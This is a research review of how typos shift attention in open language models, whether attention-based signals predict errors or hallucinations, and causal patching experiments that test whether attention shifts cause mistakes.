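Zhu and colleagues measured where attention goes. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a text) and GSM8K (school maths problems). They corrupted 5% to 30% of words with keyboard noise (one neighbouring-key typo per word) or letter swaps, and inserted filler as a comparison. The table gives accuracy at the 10% rate, averaged over the four benchmarks.

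| Model | Clean | Keyboard noise | Letter swaps | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% | 73% | 70% | 87% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80% | 68% | 63% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 55% | 54% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 48% | 46% | 58% |

Accuracy fell most on maths. Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 84.5% to 56.9% on GSM8K under letter swaps, but scored 84.0% with filler. Larger models are also affected. Under keyboard noise, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 9 points with reasoning mode off and 15 with it on. These figures come from only 100 questions per benchmark, and Zhu and colleagues could not observe GPT-5.4's attention because the model is closed.

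Zhu and colleagues argue that misspelt words draw attention because they split into extra tokens that are often rare or unusual. At the 30% rate, keyboard noise added new tokens equal to 14.7% of the clean prompt's length, compared with 4.8% for filler.

Filler is harmless, which is good evidence that longer prompts are not the problem. A more direct test, which compared typos with neutral padding of the same length, is less convincing. On 500 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2% with keyboard noise and 66.2% with padding, a difference of ten problems that could easily be chance. Letter swaps fragmented the prompts just as much as keyboard noise, yet the model scored 68.2% with them, better than with padding. The losses are also far smaller than in the main experiment, where the same model lost 18 points on GSM8K to keyboard noise and 28 to swaps at the same nominal rate. Zhu and colleagues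 acknowledge that the swap result does not fit and rely instead on a regression over many more examples.

Fragmentation alone is also not enough to do damage. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 GSM8K problems containing the kinds of character errors that text-scanning software makes. These errors broke up more words than letter swaps did, but accuracy was 91%, compared with 79% with swaps and 95% on clean text. They attribute the difference to the resulting pieces, which are familiar after scanning errors but strange after swaps.

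### How much attention the fragments take

When letter swaps affected 30% of words, the diversion ratio was 0.527 in Qwen3.5-9B, 0.299 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.211 in Mistral-7B and 0.172 in Llama-3.1-8B. Keyboard noise gave somewhat lower ratios in the same order, from 0.448 to 0.144, and filler always gave ratios below 0.025. At this 30% rate, the models scored close to chance on some tasks, including 45% to 54% on PIQA, where each question has two options. At the milder 10% rate, the models retained much of their ability, and the ratios under swaps ranged from 0.307 in Qwen to 0.101 in Llama.

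How high these numbers are depends on how much of the prompt is corrupted. If the 14.7% of new tokens under keyboard noise is a fair estimate of that share, Llama's 0.144 is about what evenly spread attention would give, and Qwen's 0.448 is about three times that level. The estimate is rough because it averages over four tokenizers and only two of the benchmarks.

Attention sinks could account for part of the ranking. Models with strong sinks have lower diversion ratios even if their fragments receive just as much of the remaining attention. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the first token at least 80% of their attention, so at least about 37% of the model's attention goes to that token. If the same held for these prompts, the fragments' 14.4% would be at least about 23% of the remaining attention, well above an even share.

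Qwen3.5-9B is also a special case because it combines standard attention with a different mechanism, so its high ratio may have little to do with its tokenizer. Vocabulary size does not explain the order of the other three models. Of those three, Gemma has the largest vocabulary and the highest ratio, but Mistral has the smallest vocabulary and the second-highest ratio.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the diverted attention peaks in layers 11 to 15 and again in the last three layers, 30 to 32, on all four benchmarks. In Qwen3.5-9B, it is strongest towards the final layers. Zhu and colleagues associate the middle layers with combining context and the final ones with preparing the prediction, so typos may affect both stages.

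Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, describe heads that seem to do the reverse. They inserted invisible characters after every character of a problem, which turns "the" into the separate letters t, h and e with junk tokens in between. With three junk characters after each letter, some heads in Qwen3-14B attended mainly to the real letters. The evidence is a heat map without numbers. It is compatible with the diversion results because a head can ignore junk tokens without losing information about the word, whereas the fragments of "expkains" are all that the model has left of "explains".

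### Does an older result contradict this?

Ruscio, Maiorca and Silvestri (2023), in *Attention-Likelihood Relationship in Transformers*, found that words attend less to themselves when they are unexpected. They took about 20,000 example sentences from WordNet and replaced one word in each with a word to which the model assigned a low probability in that position. They measured how much the token in that position attended to itself, averaged over the heads of a layer. In the last layer of RoBERTa-base, this fell from 0.124 to 0.043. RoBERTa-large and the multilingual XLM-R showed similar drops.

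This need not conflict with the finding that typos attract attention, because the two studies measure different entries of the attention matrix. Ruscio and colleagues measure only the diagonal entry, which is the token's attention to itself. The diversion ratio also includes every other token's attention to the corrupted one. For example, suppose that in a ten-token sentence the unexpected token's attention to itself falls from 0.124 to 0.043, while each of the other nine tokens raises its attention to that token from 0.10 to 0.12. The total attention the token receives then rises from 1.024 to 1.123.

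The drop also does not occur in every layer. In BERT, self-attention fell in the first two layers and the last three but rose in the seven between them, for example from 0.038 to 0.060 in the eighth. In RoBERTa-base, it rose in several middle and late layers before falling sharply in the last one. A diversion ratio averaged over all layers would combine these rises and falls.

The models differ too, since Ruscio and colleagues studied ones that read in both directions and learn by filling in missing words. BERT's training also replaces some words at random and has the model restore the originals, which directly rewards it for discounting a word that doesn't fit. GPT-style models learn only to predict the next token, so they don't get this training. The perturbations differ as well, because replacing a whole word with a wrong one is not the same as splitting the right word into pieces.

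Ruscio and colleagues also report that when a token attends less to itself, the freed attention spreads uniformly over the rest of the sentence. They base this on a statistical test that found no significant difference between the other weights before and after the replacement. But this result does not show that the spread is uniform, especially when only about 0.08 of attention is shared among nine or so tokens. The two studies are therefore compatible, though neither confirms the other. Measuring both quantities in one GPT-style model, on the same typos, would show whether fragments attend less to themselves while receiving more attention from other tokens.

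### Synonyms and paraphrases

The main evidence on synonyms is one row in Chan and colleagues' table of correlations. Replacing words with synonyms gives weaker correlations than replacing them with random words, both for previous-token heads (−0.195 against −0.359) and for induction heads (0.329 against 0.503). Synonyms also change the output less. At the 30% replacement rate, GPT-2's average prediction loss rose from 3.92 to 5.43 with synonyms and to 7.38 with random words.

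A correlation across heads doesn't show that attention moves less when the meaning survives, because small and large shifts can produce the same ranking of heads. The paper does not give the average entropy change for synonyms, and part of the effect may come from WordNet synonyms that change the meaning.

A brief search found no measurements of attention shifts under full paraphrase. The segment-level divergence that Li and colleagues propose could measure them, since it requires matching stretches of text rather than matching tokens. It would be useful to compare paraphrases with edits of similar size that change the meaning, because a large shift under paraphrase would be hard to interpret without knowing how far attention moves when the meaning changes.

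## Do larger attention shifts go with more errors?

Typos shift attention and lower accuracy, and there is good evidence that heavier damage to a prompt increases both effects. There is much less evidence that, among equally damaged prompts, those with larger attention shifts fail more often, or that attention shifts reveal errors that the model's own confidence doesn't indicate, which would make them useful as a warning.

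### More typos, more diversion, more errors

The table shows Zhu and colleagues' measurements for two of their models as they swapped letters in more words. Accuracy is averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Words with swapped letters | Llama-3.1-8B: diversion ratio | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Qwen3.5-9B: diversion ratio | Qwen3.5-9B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70% | – | 87% |
| 5% | 0.061 | 61% | 0.190 | 78% |
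| 10% | 0.101 | 54% | 0.307 | 70% |
| 20% | 0.148 | 41% | 0.451 | 53% |
| 30% | 0.172 | 36% | 0.527 | 42% |

In both models, diversion rises and accuracy falls at every step. This is only weak evidence that attention is related to the errors, because corrupting more tokens raises the diversion ratio whether or not accuracy falls.

The same ratio can also go with different accuracy losses in different models. Qwen has more diversion with 5% of words damaged than Llama has with 30%, yet Qwen loses about 9 points of accuracy and Llama loses 34. Qwen's unusual architecture doesn't fully explain this, because Gemma-2-9B, a standard transformer, reaches a ratio of 0.186 with 10% of words damaged and loses 17 points. A warning threshold set on one model would therefore not carry over to another.

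### Comparing equally damaged prompts

Zhu and colleagues pooled 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. The cases cover all four models, benchmarks and typo rates, and both keyboard noise and letter swaps. They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of the answer flipping to wrong changed with each measurement. Diversion had an odds ratio of 1.26 per standard deviation, so if half the answers flip at average diversion, about 56% flip one standard deviation higher. Fragmentation, the number of new tokens relative to the length of the clean prompt, had an odds ratio of 1.93, which would raise the same 50% to 66%.

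Because this regression mixes typo rates, diversion may be a proxy for typo severity. Mixing models could also hide a real link, since Qwen has by far the highest diversion but lost a smaller share of its accuracy than Llama under 10% swaps (19% against 23%). Zhu and colleagues ran another regression that included both fragmentation and the change in prompt length but not diversion, so it can't show whether diversion predicts anything that fragmentation does not.

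They also compared answers that flipped with those that didn't at each level of corruption, and found higher diversion in the flipped cases, most clearly at low and moderate levels. This is their best evidence for a link at fixed severity, though they present it as a chart without effect sizes. The same typo rate can also damage some prompts more than others. Five typos might produce eight fragments in one prompt and fourteen in another, and the second prompt would have both more diversion and less readable text.

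Comparing tasks gives much weaker evidence against a link between diversion and errors than the raw scores suggest. In Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K shows less diversion than BoolQ, yet letter swaps at the 10% rate lower accuracy by 27.8 points on GSM8K and only 8.2 on BoolQ. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the amount of diversion does not predict the damage to a task. But guessing gets about half of BoolQ's yes/no questions right, while a guess at a maths problem is almost always wrong. As a share of the margin over guessing, the loss under swaps is 40% for GSM8K and 25% for BoolQ. Under keyboard noise the order reverses, with losses of 26% for GSM8K and 33% for BoolQ. In any case, a difference between tasks does not show whether diversion predicts errors within a task.

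### Which words the typos hit

A smaller regression keeps severity fixed by using only letter swaps at the 10% rate. It covers 237 observations from four models on GSM8K problems that the model had solved in clean form. The regression includes three possible predictors of a flip: whether a typo hit a number, the share of corrupted tokens, and the diversion ratio. Only damage to a number predicted flips. Answers flipped in 77% of cases when a typo hit a number and in 33% otherwise, while diversion had no detectable effect (p = 0.65).

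A p-value of 0.65 doesn't show that the effect is zero. For the share of corrupted tokens, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.58 to 3.45, so the data are compatible with anything from a 42% drop in the odds to more than a tripling. Diversion is probably strongly correlated with that share, and 237 observations are too few to separate their effects reliably.

The result for numbers also depends partly on how answers are scored. Zhu and colleagues observe that a damaged number is still a valid number and is too short to fragment, so some of these flips may be correct answers to a different question. A cleaner test would leave out prompts with damaged numbers or score them against the new answer.

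Zhu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they chose which words to damage. They used GSM-IC, a version of GSM8K with irrelevant sentences added to the problems, and swapped letters either in the text needed for the answer or in an equally long irrelevant stretch. Across 400 observations from four models, damaging the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21.0 points (95% interval 14.5 to 28.0). Damaging the irrelevant text lowered it by 2.5 points (−1.2 to 6.2), which is compatible with no loss.

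Attention went to the fragments in both conditions, so a model can divert attention to them and still answer correctly. But Zhu and colleagues don't report how much attention the fragments took in each condition. If fragments in relevant text drew more, larger shifts would still have gone with more errors. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that diversion does harm when it takes attention away from evidence that the model can't recover from the rest of the prompt. A quantity in a maths problem usually appears only once, whereas the model can often guess a misspelt verb from its context. This explanation fits the results, and it would explain why a measure that ignores which text the typo damaged predicts errors poorly.

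### Detectors that read attention

Other researchers have used attention to detect wrong answers, especially hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Most of these detectors use a static pattern, the attention on a single prompt and its answer, because a user who mistypes a question doesn't also supply a clean version for comparison.

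One such detector measures how far each head's attention is from an even spread. Van Dijk (2026) explains in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* that the KL divergence from an even row of T tokens equals ln T minus the row's entropy. The row (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) from the earlier examples scores 0.30, and an even row scores 0. A regression trained on labelled answers selects heads and estimates, for each one, whether concentrated attention goes with right or wrong answers.

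*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to predicting a shift. It estimates how easily the attention would move, without moving it, by computing 1 − Σ a_i² for each row. This is the sum of the multipliers a_i (1 − a_i), which set how strongly each weight responds to its own score. The row (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives 0.46, and a saturated row with 99% on one token gives about 0.02.

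They hypothesise that training makes attention more stable for facts the model has learnt, so high values of the measure should accompany wrong answers. They tested this on five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. The measure fell on newly learnt examples relative to a control group, but only by 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Attention sinks may be part of what these methods detect. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) build a detector from the attention that sinks receive, and argue mathematically that earlier attention-based detectors also depend on sinks. Their classifier relies mostly on sinks with large value vectors. These sinks can change a head's output, unlike the near-empty first token described earlier.

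*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) applies the approach to models that take spoken input, training classifiers on measures such as the share of attention that goes to the audio.

Two other methods do measure a change, though not in attention weights between a clean and a perturbed prompt. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026) tracks the outputs of attention heads as a model works through a problem, and scores how far they drift in directions typical of wrong solutions. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces ASMI, which switches off random heads in one layer and measures how much the model's predictions then disagree.

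The table compares these detectors. Perplexity is high when a model assigns a low probability to its answer, token entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are at each token, and semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. PR-AUC is an alternative to AUROC that focuses on how well a detector finds errors.

| Detector | Static pattern or change? | Result | Baseline | Transfer to new data |
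|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Dijk | Static | AUROC 0.78 on HotpotQA with Mistral-7B | Perplexity 0.55, semantic entropy 0.70 | Results come from cross-validation within each dataset |
| Ostmeier and colleagues | Static | AUROC 0.736 over five models and five datasets, without training | Token entropy 0.646 | A trained version helps on familiar domains only |
| Speech detector | Static | PR-AUC up to 0.23 above baselines | Included in the result | Fails from speech recognition to translation |
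| Li, Guruprasad and colleagues | Drift in head outputs during an answer | AUROC above 0.65 in the best heads | None in the detection test | Works on held-out problems from the same dataset |
| Kim, Ji and colleagues | Disagreement between copies with different heads switched off | AUROC 0.54 to 0.60 beyond confidence and entropy, in five of six settings | 0.50, by construction | At chance when the model answers from memory |

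The five do not measure attention shifts under input perturbation, so their successes are not direct evidence that such shifts predict errors. They do show that attention contains some information about correctness.

The margins over the baselines should also be treated with some caution. Van Dijk took the HotpotQA baseline figures from another paper, and the attention detector was trained on labelled answers from that dataset, whereas perplexity needs no labels. On TriviaQA, a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors scored 0.850, slightly better than the attention detector's 0.835. The attention detector did best on TruthfulQA, at around 0.9, but that test had only 216 samples.

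Ostmeier and colleagues use no training and fix in advance which direction should signal an error, so their average lead over token entropy is more convincing. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, token entropy was the best of the untrained scores.

Classifiers trained on attention features repeatedly transfer poorly. In the speech study, classifiers that used about 100 heads instead of over 1,000 performed similarly on familiar data and better on new data, which suggests that the larger classifiers had learnt quirks of their training set. Even the smaller classifiers still transferred poorly to a different task.

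### Does attention add anything to confidence?

A model's output probabilities already indicate when its answer is uncertain, so an internal signal is worth measuring only if it helps detect errors that those probabilities miss. Kim, Ji and colleagues test directly whether a signal does this, but the signal they use is reliance on particular heads, not attention shifts.

The procedure turns off each head in the chosen layer with 15% probability, and repeats this 40 times on the same answer. The attention weights in that layer don't change, because the method removes only the heads' outputs. The score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. With two runs, this equals the JSD between their predictions. It is ln 2 if one run is certain of "bedroom" and the other is certain of "garden", and zero if both split their probability evenly between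 the two words, because their predictions are then identical. A refined version discounts disagreement between similar tokens such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

The disagreement score correlates strongly with ordinary entropy, at around 0.9 on one benchmark. Kim, Ji and colleagues therefore removed the part of the score that confidence and entropy could predict, and tested whether the remainder still separated right answers from wrong ones. When the answer was in a supplied text, the remainder reached an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.60 in five of six combinations of model and dataset. One of those five, SQuAD with Qwen3-4B, fell to 0.501 when they drew new random masks. On TriviaQA without supporting documents, the remainder was at chance for both models they tested.

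These effects are small, but they are concentrated among confident answers, where a warning would be most useful. On BabiQA, a set of short synthetic stories with questions, confident answers were wrong 31% of the time when disagreement was high and 10% when it was low. Kim, Ji and colleagues then took the more confident half of all answers and discarded the half of those with the most disagreement. The error rate fell from 16.0% to 5.6%, compared with 9.2% when they used entropy instead. On TriviaQA, entropy worked slightly better. Adding the disagreement score to an error predictor that covered all confidence levels did not improve it.

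They also tested RAUQ, an earlier method that reads attention from selected heads. They compared its two versions and found that its competitive results came from an entropy term in the formula, not from attention. Other attention detectors that mix in output probabilities could have the same problem, so their designers should report each part's results separately.

Changes in the model's answer offer a simpler way to predict errors than attention shifts. Measuring a shift already requires running the model on two versions of the prompt, so the two answers can be compared as well. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) scores agreement by generating k paraphrases, taking the model's most probable answer to each, and computing the share that match the most common answer. If four of five paraphrases give B, the score is 0.8. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, since a model can repeat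 the same mistake five times, but an attention shift would have to improve on this score as a predictor of errors.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a hallucination detector that performs well using counterfactual edits to the input, with an AUROC of 0.931 on a Llama model and 0.850 on a Mistral model. Using attention to select which edits to run reduced the number of queries by about 30%, but lowered the AUROC to 0.922 on Llama and 0.803 on Mistral. Selecting by gradients worked better on Llama, reducing queries by 45% with an AUROC of 0.928.

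### What a fair test needs

The attention shift caused by a perturbation should first be compared with the shift caused by harmless edits. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how misleading results can be without such a comparison. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of cases, but paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. They also reanalysed a study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. Their method still found clear gender bias in a task that predicts people's occupations from short biographies, so it doesn't erase every effect.

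Yang and colleagues match the paraphrase to the original edit by the share of tokens changed, aiming for a difference of no more than half a percentage point. For each prompt they then calculate

Δ = d(clean, edited) − d(clean, paraphrased)

where d is a distance such as JSD, and test whether Δ is positive on average. They compare the model's output probabilities, but d could equally be an attention shift. If typos move attention no further than paraphrases of the same size, the shift is a general response to edited text and not a sign of trouble. Paraphrases would require the segment-level measure from earlier. Yang and colleagues' other baseline, an irrelevant sentence placed before the prompt, leaves the original wording intact and is easier to align.

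To keep severity fixed, all prompts should have the same kind of typo at the same rate, and the analysis should control for the number of fragments the typos produced. It would help to record the change in the probability of the correct answer as well as flips, because a typo can lower that probability from 95% to 85% without changing the chosen answer.

If researchers select heads because they predict errors, they need to evaluate them on different prompts, since some heads can score well by chance. Suppose a scan covers 128 heads, 32 in each of four layers. If the heads were independent and carried no information, and each AUROC had a standard error of 0.05, the best would still be expected to reach about 0.63. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues partly guard against this by keeping all solutions to the same problem together in either the training or the test data. But they highlight heads that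 scored above 0.65 on the test problems themselves, so an unbiased estimate for those heads would require a third set of problems.

Researchers also have to choose which layers to use. Kim, Ji and colleagues use the same depth for every model and task, which leaves less room for tuning, but they chose that depth based on its average performance on the benchmarks they report.

Repeated prompts also make a dataset look larger than it is. When four models answer the same damaged problem, one typo can cause four errors. With four answers per problem and a correlation of 0.5 between them, 237 observations carry about as much information as 95 independent ones (237 / (1 + 3 × 0.5)). Zhu and colleagues account for this by clustering the standard errors by prompt in their regression on numbers. Kim, Ji and colleagues similarly group 5,000 SQuAD questions by the 1,934 passages they come from.

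With these controls, the comparison between attention shifts and confidence can follow the ASMI test. Researchers would first fit a model that predicts errors from the output's confidence, its entropy and whether the answer changed between the two prompts. They would then check on new prompts whether adding the attention shift improves the prediction. Zhu and colleagues did not compare diversion with any of these output signals, so their results don't show whether it would have given an earlier or better warning than the model's own probabilities.

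## Do the attention shifts cause the errors?

A typo changes the tokens a model reads, which in turn changes its attention. Because the two changes occur together, comparing correctly spelt and misspelt prompts can't show which one causes a wrong answer. To separate them, researchers have to intervene inside the model, either by changing the attention on a correctly spelt prompt or by restoring the original attention on a misspelt one.

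Disrupting attention in a clean run tests whether a change in attention can cause an error by itself, while repairing it in a corrupted run tests whether clean attention is enough to restore the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows how these tests can give different results, using a small circuit that recognises "Nobel Peace". An attention head passes on the word "Nobel", and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". In a clean run, corrupting any of these parts breaks the circuit. In a corrupted run, restoring the neuron is the only single repair that works, because each of the other parts supplies only some of the neuron's input. So if clean attention fails to restore an answer, the attention shift may still be one of several causes.

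The technique in that example, activation patching, copies internal values from one run of a model into another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a value from a clean run may not fit the corrupted run, and that redundant circuits can make the result hard to interpret. It recommends also removing the same component and running control patches that copy unrelated values. However, *reward-lens* (2026) notes that removing a component by setting its output to zero can push a model into internal states that it doesn't normally reach.

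### Changing attention without changing the words

*Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention* (Liong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HackAttend, a method that changes a model's attention directly and leaves the input text unchanged. The paper tests it on BERT-base models fine-tuned on four tasks. HackAttend ranks the layers and heads by how much the model's answer depends on them. Within a head, it uses gradients to find the 1% of attention entries whose removal should do the most harm. It blocks these entries before the softmax, so their weights become zero and the others in the row grow. It works through the heads until the prediction changes or no heads are left.

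The success rate in the table is the share of correct predictions that became wrong.

| Task | Accuracy before | Success with chosen entries | Success with random entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM (questions about dialogues) | 64.7% | 98.9% | 61.7% |
| HellaSwag | 39.6% | 99.9% | 88.4% |
| ReClor (logical reasoning) | 51.8% | 100% | 77.9% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 93.9% | 27.4% | 0.6% |

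Changes to attention can therefore cause errors even when every word is intact. But HackAttend searches for the worst case, using the correct label to choose its edits and trying again whenever one fails. A typo isn't chosen to cause an error, and it changes many scores by varying amounts, whereas HackAttend blocks a few entries completely. Choosing the edits at random is less contrived, but it also involved many attempts, averaging between 40 and 76 model queries on the three vulnerable tasks.

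The difference between tasks may have more to do with confidence than with attention. HellaSwag has four options, so a model that scores 39.6% is not far above guessing, and it probably scored many of its correct answers only slightly higher than the alternatives. Almost any disturbance could change those answers. Liong and colleagues suggest instead that sentiment depends on local keywords and so needs less attention to context. They didn't test either explanation.

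The edits may also be larger than 1%. On ReClor, Liong and colleagues report an average of 2,151 changed entries per edited matrix. Their texts have at most 128 tokens, so a matrix has at most 16,384 entries, and 1% of that is about 164. The count might combine several heads or answer options, but they define it as an average per matrix. Liong and colleagues also turned their idea into a training method called S-Attend. They did not test models that generate text.

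### Putting clean attention into a misspelt prompt

Zhu and colleagues tried to repair the attention shifts that typos actually produce. They used their four open models and swapped letters in 10% of the words in GSM8K problems, with 100 problems per model. For each problem, they ran the clean prompt and stored the attention scores of every head. They then ran the misspelt prompt with one of three repairs:

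- **Clean attention.** They replaced the misspelt prompt's scores with the stored ones, using the token map and the ln K correction described earlier. They then applied the causal mask and recomputed the softmax. The values still came from the misspelt tokens.
- **Clean content.** They replaced the embedding at each corrupted position with that of the matching clean token.
- **Both.** They made the two repairs together.

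They report the result as a recovery ratio:

recovery = (accuracy after repair − accuracy with typos) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with typos)

For example, Llama lost 34 correct answers out of 100 because of typos. Repairing both attention and content brought back 24 of them, a ratio of 71% (24/34). A ratio of 100% would be a full repair, and a negative ratio means the model did worse than with the typos alone. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

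| Repair | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers lost to typos, per 100 | 34 | 24 | 22 | 14 |
| Attention only | −41% (−88 to −8) | −25% (−87 to +10) | −59% (−164 to −3) | −164% (−625 to −64) |
| Content only | +56% (+24 to +88) | +25% (−8 to +56) | −27% (−100 to +15) | +21% (−100 to +83) |
| Both | +71% (+41 to +103) | +54% (+17 to +94) | +45% (+9 to +79) | −50% (−300 to +18) |
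| Interaction | +56% (+11 to +117) | +54% (+5 to +131) | +132% (+56 to +280) | +93% (+8 to +384) |

Restoring clean attention alone lowered accuracy in all four models, though Mistral's interval includes zero. Restoring clean content alone clearly helped only Llama. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in every model except Qwen.

In every model, the two repairs together recover more than the sum of what each recovers alone, which is a positive interaction. Zhu and colleagues conclude that attention and content are coupled, meaning that directing attention to the right tokens helps only if those tokens are intact.

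The interaction doesn't show how much the attention shift itself contributes to the errors, but we can estimate this by counting the extra answers that clean attention restores once the content is already clean. In Llama, clean content alone restores 19 answers and both repairs together restore 24, so clean attention adds 5. The following table converts the other percentages back into answers.

| Change in correct answers per 100 from adding clean attention | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
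|---|---|---|---|---|
| With misspelt content | −14 | −6 | −13 | −23 |
| With clean content | +5 | +7 | +16 | −10 |

On this measure, the attention shift accounts for 15% of the lost answers in Llama, 29% in Mistral and 73% in Gemma. Zhu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences, and a change of five answers in a hundred could easily be due to chance. Gemma's figure is also inflated because the model, oddly, lost six answers when only the content was clean.

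Clean attention hurt Qwen whether the content was clean or perturbed. Its interaction is positive only because the harm was smaller with clean content. Zhu and colleagues warn that Qwen's ratios are unstable because it lost only 14 correct answers to typos, so each answer moves the ratio by 7 percentage points, compared with 3 in Llama. But Qwen's loss of 23 answers under clean attention is also the largest in absolute terms. The transplant may suit Qwen poorly, since some of its layers use a different mechanism and have no attention scores to restore.

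These estimates also depend on how the content repair worked. Zhu and colleagues describe it as clean embeddings under a corrupted attention pattern, but they report no step that holds the corrupted scores fixed. Without such a step, the clean embeddings would produce new queries and keys, and most of the attention shift would disappear along with the typos. The content repair would then include much of the attention repair.

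In that case, the extra gain from repairing both could come partly from correcting a side effect of the content repair. When a misspelt word has split into three fragments, the content repair writes the clean word's embedding into all three positions, so the word appears three times. The transplanted scores include a correction for repeated tokens, which the content repair lacks.

### Why would clean attention make things worse?

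Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm from clean attention to damaged numbers. If a typo has turned 48 into 84, attention aimed correctly at that number retrieves the wrong value. This explains why clean attention fails to help, but not why it lowers accuracy further, because the misspelt prompt contains no intact copy of the number for the corrupted attention pattern to retrieve either.

Another possibility is that the model needs the shifted attention to make sense of the typo. When a typo splits a word into several tokens, the model has to combine information from those tokens and the surrounding text to work out what the word was. The word was a single token in the clean prompt, so the attention pattern from that prompt doesn't show how to combine the pieces. Forcing the model to use that pattern in every layer would make the word harder to recover. If so, part of the attention shift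 helps the model handle the typo, and training the model to suppress it could do harm.

The harm could also come from the transplant itself. The stored scores belong to a run with different internal vectors and usually a different number of tokens, the mismatch that *From Approximation to Emergence* warns about. Zhu and colleagues checked that their code leaves the model's output unchanged when the prompt contains no typos. That rules out some programming errors, but it doesn't show what happens when the two runs differ. They could have tested this by splitting correctly spelt words into extra tokens, inserting the scores from the unsplit prompt and measuring the fall in accuracy. If it were just as large, we could infer little about typos from the harm.

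All of this evidence comes from one task and one typo rate. Zhu and colleagues also ran the experiment on BoolQ, but typos lowered the models' scores by only 4 to 10 points there, too little for a stable recovery ratio. The token map covers only the prompt, and the protocol doesn't specify how the repair handles attention from tokens the model generates while working through its answer.

### Damping attention and replacing tokens

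Zhu and colleagues also tried reducing attention to unusual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how far each token's internal vector lies from the average vector, called this distance s_j, and rescaled the attention weights:

Ã_ij = A_ij · σ(−λ s_j)

Here σ is the logistic function, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how strong the damping is. On 200 examples per setting, stronger damping lowered accuracy more, by up to 31 points on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the corrupted fragments to reconstruct the intended words.

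The formula is too blunt to establish that. Distances are never negative, so σ(−λ s_j) is at most one half, and every token loses at least half of its attention weight, whether or not it contains a typo. With λ = 0.5 and a distance of 10, a token keeps less than 1% of its weight. The formula also doesn't rescale the rows to sum to one, so the heads' outputs may shrink. An attention sink could also count as an outlier. Zhu and colleagues don't report applying the same damping to clean prompts, which would have shown how much of the loss was unrelated to typos.

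A gentler version, attention calibration, moves attention away from tokens with unusual vectors. With it, accuracy fell from 64% to 61% on BoolQ with keyboard noise, from 83% to 82% on BoolQ with letter swaps, and from 22% to 18% on HellaSwag with keyboard noise. With 100 examples in each test, these drops are not convincing evidence of harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either. The HellaSwag test was nearly uninformative, because even without calibration the model scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

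Zhu and colleagues had more success when they replaced embeddings. In 100 GSM8K problems with keyboard noise, they looked for tokens that didn't occur within five positions of the same place in the clean prompt. They replaced each one's embedding with the most similar embedding from that stretch, provided the two were similar enough. This changed about three of roughly 75 tokens per problem and raised accuracy from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% on clean prompts. They treat the gain as an effect of content that doesn't depend on attention, but replacing embeddings also changes the queries and keys, and therefore attention.

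Replacing all the fragments with the clean words' exact tokens restored full accuracy in all four models. Zhu and colleagues call this an oracle because it requires the original text, and they acknowledge that the result holds by construction. The replacement recreates the clean prompt, so it can't separate the effects of content and attention. The combined repair stopped at 45% to 71%, probably because the transplant was approximate, with repeated words and unmatched tokens, and not because of a third source of damage. Restoring clean content and clean attention perfectly would also have recreated the clean run.

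Zhu and colleagues also argue that coupling explains why fixes such as spell-checking don't work reliably, since each repairs only content or only attention. But a correct spelling fix restores the original tokens, and the model then computes clean attention from them, so the difficulty is in finding the right word. Their automatic repair, which had no access to the clean text, recovered the original word 67% to 70% of the time and had a false-repair rate of 22% to 25%. It produced no significant gain in any of eight combinations of model and task.

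### Restoring whole heads

Copying a head's whole output avoids pairing clean attention weights with corrupted values, because both come from the clean run. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, did this for all the heads in a group of layers. They disturbed the internal vectors in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small language model, then restored the attention outputs from the undisturbed run. This undid 28.4% of the damage to the model's predictions when they had rotated the vectors, and 15.2% when they had changed only the vectors' lengths.

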